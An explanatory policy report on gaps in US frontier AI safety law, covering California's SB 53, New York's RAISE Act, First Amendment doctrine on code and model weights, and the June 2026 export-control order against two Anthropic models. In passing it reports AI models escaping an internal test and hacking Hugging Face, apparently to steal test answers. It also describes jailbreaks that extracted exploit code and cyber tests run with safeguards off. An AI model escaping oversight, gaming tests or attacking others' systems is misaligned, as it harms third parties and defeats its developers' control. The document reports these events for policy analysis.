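# Can export controls, computing checks, liability, insurance and national-security powers fill the gaps in US frontier AI safety law?

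## What do AI safety laws written to survive free-speech challenges leave uncovered?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Congress has passed no general statute on their safety, but some states have passed laws. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois now has its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

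The California and New York acts require developers to publish documents and report accidents, but they give no official the power to stop a dangerous release. This is partly because the First Amendment protects speech, and a duty to disclose is usually easier to defend in court than a duty to ask permission. A speech-resilient law is one drafted to survive a First Amendment challenge, usually by requiring disclosure instead of approval. Such laws leave some risks uncovered, so lawyers and policymakers have looked to other instruments, including export controls, identity checks on the buyers of chips and cloud computing, tort liability, compulsory insurance and national-security statutes.

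### Weights, hosted access and open-weight release

California's SB 53 defines a model's weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). No person writes these numbers, and no one can understand the model just by reading them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) reports that leading experts needed months and large computing resources to begin to interpret a medium-sized model. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

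Most people use frontier models through hosted access, sending requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore refuse a request, monitor an account, quickly change the model or withdraw it. OpenAI says it limits cyber assistance from its Astra model more strictly for accounts it rates as higher risk. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

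In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The provider's controls do not apply to downloaded copies. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. SB 53 nonetheless uses "deploy" for both hosted access and open-weight release, defining it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It requires the same paperwork for both.

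### What the First Amendment restricts

The First Amendment restricts state and federal governments, so a private company does not violate it by refusing to answer a question or closing an account. When a law burdens speech, how much the government must prove to defend it depends on the kind of burden.

Content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its topic or message, are the hardest to defend. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most of them, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. The Lawfare contributors, who favour a lenient approach to AI safety rules, agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, see a First Amendment problem in regulating what developers write in the documents that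 set out a model's values.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. Such a law must further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must restrict speech no more than that interest requires, though it does not have to be the least restrictive law possible. Courts have accepted preventing petty crime as a substantial interest, so preventing mass casualties would presumably qualify too.

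Forcing someone to speak also burdens free speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Laws that compel other kinds of statements are legally risky. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that parts of a state transparency law were probably unconstitutional. The law made social-media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said forced them to take positions on contested subjects. SB 53 is easier to defend because it mostly concerns a company's tests and procedures for its own product, but an assessment of catastrophic risk also contains a good deal of opinion.

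A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that such restraints are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government cited national security. If releasing a model counts as speech, a rule that no one may release one without a safety licence would face the same presumption. Lawyers disagree about whether it does count, especially for weights, but a legislature that avoids licensing does not have to win that argument.

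The First Amendment alone does not explain why the laws are modest. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons for mass killing, or to put precautions in place. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it would also have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly. The Lawfare contributors thought the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

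The bill that followed, SB 53, was weakened before enactment, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. The bill's defenders give a more principled reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which premature rules may entrench bad policy while delay leaves society exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. All three explanations are probably partly true, and all three lead to a law based on disclosure.

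### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Both acts center on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

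A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller company's transparency report contains little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.

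Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. They must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and, by default every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use.

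| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
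| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | None | None |

In both states, these penalties apply only to large developers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident but faces no fine for failing to do so. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

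According to BillTrack50's summary, an earlier version of New York's law prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the law close to California's.

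Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This looks like a licensing requirement, but nothing in the section lets an official reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file it. The new office can make rules, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these may add further reporting and publication duties, so the law can grow, though mainly by requiring more disclosure.

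Both acts restrain releases only indirectly, by penalizing a large developer that violates its own framework. That framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy. A company that promised never to release a model above a certain danger level, and then released one, would owe a penalty. But the company chooses the level and can change it, so long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In February, Nolan (2026) reported one such dispute, in which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes the accusation and says that its safety report merely clarified ambiguous language in its framework. Both acts leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general might also seek an injunction under general consumer-protection law, but the case would concern a broken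 promise or a false statement.

Moses describes two laws California has enacted since SB 53. SB 813 sets up a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures. The recommendations that followed in November include a "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported. If the legislature enacts this proposal, California will have gone beyond requiring disclosure, and courts may have to decide how the First Amendment applies.

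### The gaps

The lack of a power to block a deployment matters more as models become more capable. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for measuring how well a model can hack. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

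The test had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it tested a version the public does not get. Despite these limits, the institute considers that both models meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the results came out. At launch, SB 53 required the company to produce a report with summaries of its own assessments. The act gave officials no power to hold the model back if they read the report and thought the safeguards too weak. The federal government has sometimes intervened by other means, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

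Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without safeguards, as the institute did in its tests. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether the safeguards stay on, which makes the institute's findings somewhat less worrying. The two acts treat publication like any other deployment, but the duties that apply afterwards are poorly suited to it. A developer must report a catastrophe within days, by which time thousands of people may hold copies. The acts also overlook most thefts. Unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category. The separate chapter of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition that also counts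 damage to property.

Internal use is the gap with the clearest real example. A company that runs a model only for its own staff has not "deployed" it, so it owes no transparency report. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on their own, found a shared message board and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

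At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's text mostly supports that view. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual catastrophic harm, meaning 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the hack may meet some of these elements but doubts that it meets them all. OpenAI acted voluntarily when it disclosed the incident, later paused some internal work on Astra over security, according to Fortune (2026), and asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California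 to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

The acts also do not cover some developers. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and a developer with a more efficient training method can build a capable model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The definition of a frontier developer also depends on who trained the model. A firm that downloads a published frontier model, uses a little computing power to remove its refusals and sells the result does not seem to qualify, and neither does a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model.

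Neither act compensates victims, and the penalties go to the state. New York's RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A hospital that lost its systems to an AI-driven attack would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which neither act changes. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's freedom to argue that some other person or factor caused the harm.

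### Four cases and four questions

How much another instrument could add depends heavily on where the weights are and who controls them. Four cases bring out the differences.

The first is a US developer's hosted model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. One identifiable company holds the weights, earns money from each use and can switch the model off. This should be the easiest kind of frontier model for the law to reach effectively, and the main question is whether an official can act before harm occurs.

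A US developer may instead publish its model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That model was weaker than the company's best hosted models, but the legal position would be the same for a stronger one. After publication, American courts and regulators can still control what the developer does but, for practical purposes, not what happens to the model. A rule that takes effect after publication can therefore punish the developer or compensate a victim, but it cannot undo the release.

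The models in the Hugging Face attack are an example of the third case, a model that its developer uses only internally. There is no customer, sale or publication, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. An instrument that depends on a transaction will be hard to apply to such a model.

The last case is a foreign open-weight model used in the United States. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and American cloud companies were offering it within weeks. American penalties pose little threat to the developer. US law can reach the hosts, the businesses that build on the model and the users, but none of them trained it.

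Export controls, computing checks, liability, insurance and national-security powers differ in what triggers them, whom they bind, whether they act before or after harm, and what legal limits they face. An export, a purchase of computing power, an injury and a presidential finding occur at very different points in a model's life. The party bound may be the developer, a supplier, an insurer or a user. Timing matters because a payment afterwards does little good if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Some legal limits lie in the wording of statutes that Congress wrote with missiles or bank transfers in mind, and others in the difficulty of enforcing American law abroad. The First Amendment may also be a limit, since the government is still stopping a release when it does so under an export statute.

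## Does using another area of law avoid the First Amendment?

A speech restriction can still be challenged under the First Amendment even if the government labels it trade policy or consumer protection. The outcome depends on what the government regulates and how. Much of the relevant law on software comes from 1990s disputes over export controls, one of the five instruments this report covers.

### The encryption cases

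As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the program text that a programmer writes, and later added instructions in English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three required a licence. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department dropped its claim to control the paper.

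In 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which now also cover AI chips. Under these rules, "exporting" encryption software included posting it on the internet where foreigners could reach it, unless the author took precautions to keep them out. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. The rules also barred judicial review of a final refusal.

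According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech, which no court had held before. She later held that both departments' licensing rules were unconstitutional prior restraints. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with her.

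Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) addressed two arguments that the government could make again about AI. The government argued first that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it, and that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government also argued that the export rules were laws of general application, like a building code that happens to cover a newspaper's printing plant. Fletcher rejected the comparison because a building permit seldom gives an official the chance to censor anyone, whereas the encryption rules routinely put scientific writing before an official. The fact that the rules covered only exports did not change the result,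 because Bernstein had a right to address foreigners, which the government did not dispute.

The opinion is a weaker guide to AI models than to source code. The panel took no view on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and model weights resemble object code more than source code like Snuffle. The government also never claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that can in rare cases justify a prior restraint.

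The panel's decision is no longer a precedent either. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption software. The court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000, and in July 2003 she ruled against Bernstein because he lacked standing to sue. Lawyers can still cite her earlier opinions, but other courts do not have to follow them.

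Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar challenge and lost in the trial court in 1998. Internet Library's *Peter Junger v. William M. Daley* quotes the trial judge's finding that people overwhelmingly export encryption software "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The export rules had changed by then, so the court told the trial judge to examine whether Junger could still challenge them. It did not decide whether the rules were valid.

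The government's side won in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, and a copyright statute forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the program was speech but that the statute targeted what the program did to DVDs, not what it conveyed to a reader. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order to stop distributing the program.

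*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) concludes from these cases that code can be speech but is not always speech. *Junger* and *Corley* are still good law, and *Corley* lets the government restrict code because of its function. But neither court approved a system in which an author needs an official's permission before publishing, so Bernstein's question about licensing is still open.

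### Laws that apply to everyone

Some laws affect speakers without raising any First Amendment question. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing an adult bookshop where customers were soliciting prostitution. The closure would end book sales there, but the reason for it had nothing to do with the books. The Court reasoned similarly about a private lawsuit in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two Minnesota newspapers had promised anonymity to a man working for a political campaign, then printed his name. He lost his job as a result. The Court allowed him to seek damages because the state's law on broken promises applies to everyone.

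When the conduct itself expresses something, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government wanted draft cards kept intact so that conscription would run smoothly, and that interest did not depend on his message.

A general law loses this easier treatment if the government applies it because of what someone communicates. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", such as money or weapons, to designated foreign terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to train one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government asked for the *O'Brien* test. The Court applied a more demanding review because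 the plaintiffs would have broken the law only by communicating a message. The majority still ruled for the government, deferring to its judgment that even peaceful training can free a terrorist group's resources for violence.

An AI developer's case could fall on either side of this line. If its agent broke into a hospital's network, a court could award damages without considering what the model had said to anyone. If a bomb-maker learned the method from its chatbot, the case would depend on the content of the answer, and *Holder* would be the closer precedent. Courts have been fairly tolerant of regulation even in cases like the second. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, notes that appeals courts have applied the *O'Brien* test to people who published instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract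 killing.

### National security in *TikTok v. Garland*

Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, American app stores and hosting companies could no longer legally distribute or maintain it. The government defended the law on two grounds: that China could collect data on some 170 million American users, and that it could secretly manipulate what they saw.

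The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, two days before the deadline. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It relied only on the data argument, finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Concern about data collection does not depend on what anyone posts, so the Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The manipulation argument would have been harder to defend as content-neutral because it concerned the content of people's feeds.

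Lawyers defending an AI restriction would want to take the same approach. They would have a good argument that a law is content-neutral if it restricts a model for its ability to break into computer networks, but no such argument if it restricts the model for its answers about Taiwan. Rules against helping people make biological weapons are harder to classify because the danger comes from the information in the text, although preventing mass killing would be about as compelling an interest as the government could offer.

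The decision may not apply to American developers, because the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The case concerned a foreign adversary's control over one platform, Congress had passed a law specifically about it, and ByteDance could have kept the app available by selling it. None of this would be true if an agency relied on an old statute to stop an American company from releasing a model.

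A First Amendment claim over a foreign open-weight model would probably come from its American users. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad, presumably including DeepSeek in China, have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for Communist propaganda from abroad before it would deliver it.

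### Are weights and outputs speech?

If a model is not speech, much of this First Amendment law does not apply. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model is speech, and the arguments about weights differ from those about outputs.

Rozenshtein thinks that weights are not speech because people do not use them to communicate with each other, and even skilled engineers cannot read them. He borrows a comparison from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who argues that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works but does not make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise class sharing weights as conduct. The algorithms used to train and run models have a better claim to protection, since engineers write them in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them at universities. On this view, a court could protect the training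 code and still allow restrictions on the weights it produces.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, in which case publishing them would carry a message. A ban on sharing weights might also interfere with people's right to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. In 2024 he replied that most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights. That reply is weaker now because open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

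Paradis divides the system the other way round. He argues that algorithms are mostly instructions, so the government may regulate them fairly freely, but that the weights of a language model are data that encode speech. Developers decide which texts go into the training data and how much each one counts. A model trained on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects people who compile other people's speech, even if they use algorithms. Paradis adds that weights can encode speech even though people can't read them, as is true of the marks on a CD-ROM. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

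The comparison with a disc is not very convincing. A disc stores a particular recording, whereas a model can generate any number of texts that contradict each other. Paradis concedes this difference but sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes it matter. His point about selection is stronger, though it supports protecting a developer's choice of viewpoint more than a model's skill at hacking. He also leaves more room for safety law than his conclusion suggests. He would allow laws against systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs, and he notes that the government has sometimes won national-security cases under strict scrutiny.

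Outputs look more like speech, because people can read them. The Lawfare contributors who defended California's SB 1047 doubt that outputs express any human's thoughts. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a beetle OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. They would treat AI as a tool for expression, with weaker protection than speech itself. They compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies.

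Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues instead that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information, whether or not a human composed it. He adds that *Moody* protects developers' choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) disagrees, and warns that lawmaking could suffer dire consequences if courts accept such arguments. *Moody* does not settle the matter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

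The argument from readers' rights is the hardest to dismiss because it does not depend on a human author. It is strongest for a hosted chatbot with millions of users, and weak for an agent that sends commands to other computers or a model that only its developer's staff can use.

### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, and argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because the protections would give the regime a chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would only be a minor inconvenience to the government if they don't.

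The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection. As the Ninth Circuit summarised the decision, a licensing scheme for speech must meet three conditions:

- Officials may hold up the speech only for a short, specified period.
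- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The government must go to court itself if it wants to suppress the speech, and must carry the burden of proof.

The encryption rules failed the first two conditions. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the last condition covers every licensing scheme. Officials also need clear standards for refusing a license, and the *Bernstein* panel found "national security and foreign policy interests" too vague. A rule that applies regardless of content may not need the full procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only adequate standards and access to judicial review for permits to hold large events in a park.

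A statute on weights could meet these conditions by listing the dangerous capabilities that justify a refusal, setting a deadline of a few weeks, and requiring the agency to seek a court order to block publication after that. *Freedman* permits a brief pause while officials decide, so the developer could not publish in the meantime. The deadline is the hard part because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published if the agency runs out of time, whereas a film that censors wrongly let through could still be withdrawn from cinemas.

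Federal practice in 2026 is far from this model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the Trump administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system. In October the administration still had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which AI models it covered. Because the framework is not formally a licence, the government might argue that *Freedman* does not apply. If a court disagreed, unpublished standards would be very hard to defend.

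### Which instruments are most exposed?

Export controls are the most exposed of the five to a First Amendment challenge, at least when they cover publishing weights or source code. The developer would first need permission from officials applying a broad national-security standard, which is close to the scheme challenged in Bernstein. Controls on chips raise almost no speech question, and controls on hosted access fall somewhere in between.

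An order under a national-security statute to keep a finished model off the market would also be a prior restraint if releasing a model is speech. But many orders under these statutes concern contracts, sales or business records, and judges tend to defer to the executive on security, as they did in *Holder*. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge even stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The First Amendment risk rises sharply if officials seem to be punishing a company for its opinions.

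Tort liability falls between the other areas of law in its exposure to First Amendment challenges. The First Amendment applies because a court that awards damages is part of the government, but courts award damages after the harm and do not stop anyone from publishing. A claim about a break-in should survive a First Amendment challenge under *Cohen*. Developers will have a stronger speech defence when the harm came from a user believing what a chatbot wrote.

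Compulsory insurance is less exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because a duty to insure concerns the ability to pay for accidents. But a duty that singled out developers of language models might invite an objection similar to the one that succeeded in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few newspapers. Letting officials set the premium would also be risky. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court struck down a parade fee that an official could raise if he expected a hostile crowd. Private insurers that set their own prices avoid this problem, since the First Amendment does not bind them.

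Identity checks on chip buyers and cloud customers are the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. The seller has to find out who the customer is and perhaps how much computing power it uses, and neither depends on what a model will output. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* gives the example of a city limiting the volume of only one genre of outdoor music, which would be unconstitutional. A threshold based on computing power is more like a volume limit for all music.

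A duty to report customers to the government compels speech, and courts may be growing less tolerant of disclosure rules. Elon Musk's xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. But Lawfare reported that he examined it more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. A cloud company that confidentially reports a customer's name and address has a weaker objection, because it publishes nothing and reveals none of its own editorial choices.

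## Can export controls stop a model that runs on its developer's servers?

Export controls are federal rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge people may send to foreign countries and foreign nationals. In June 2026 the government used them to take two frontier models offline in one evening. The models never left their developer's servers, and it is doubtful whether the law allowed the order.

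### How the controls work

Three departments run separate export control systems. The Treasury enforces sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military or similar uses. Commercial AI falls under Commerce. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces the department's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which Bernstein challenged in the 1990s.

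The best-known part of the EAR is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number and describes an item in technical terms, and the regulations set out which destinations an exporter needs a BIS licence to send it to. Most products are not on the list and can go to most places without a licence. But an unlisted product of US origin is still subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a licence based on its end user or intended use. These "catch-all controls" matter for AI because BIS has given up the only list entry written for the weights of frontier models, which was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

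BIS can impose a catch-all control on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, requiring it to get a licence for a named export. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule.

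The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, an American chip designer who shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian colleague in Texas has exported it to India under the EAR. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad.

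### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its safeguards blocked most requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, for invited institutions that do cybersecurity work.

Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called, according to Axios reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

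The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the order was necessary. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, which under the Act can reach 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the last reply came just before 10 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter.

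The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked the model's cyber abilities in general.

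David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a much more alarming account than Anthropic's, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

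Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic, though its first description omitted one result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the Amazon researchers went beyond finding bugs and, in one case, got the model to write an exploit, which is code that attacks a system through a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* maintains that the technique allowed only routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Katie Moussouris is the only outside expert known to have been given the report. Citing her response, thezvi concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down.

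Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so the government restored Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could reach the models. The approved organisations ran or defended critical infrastructure, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

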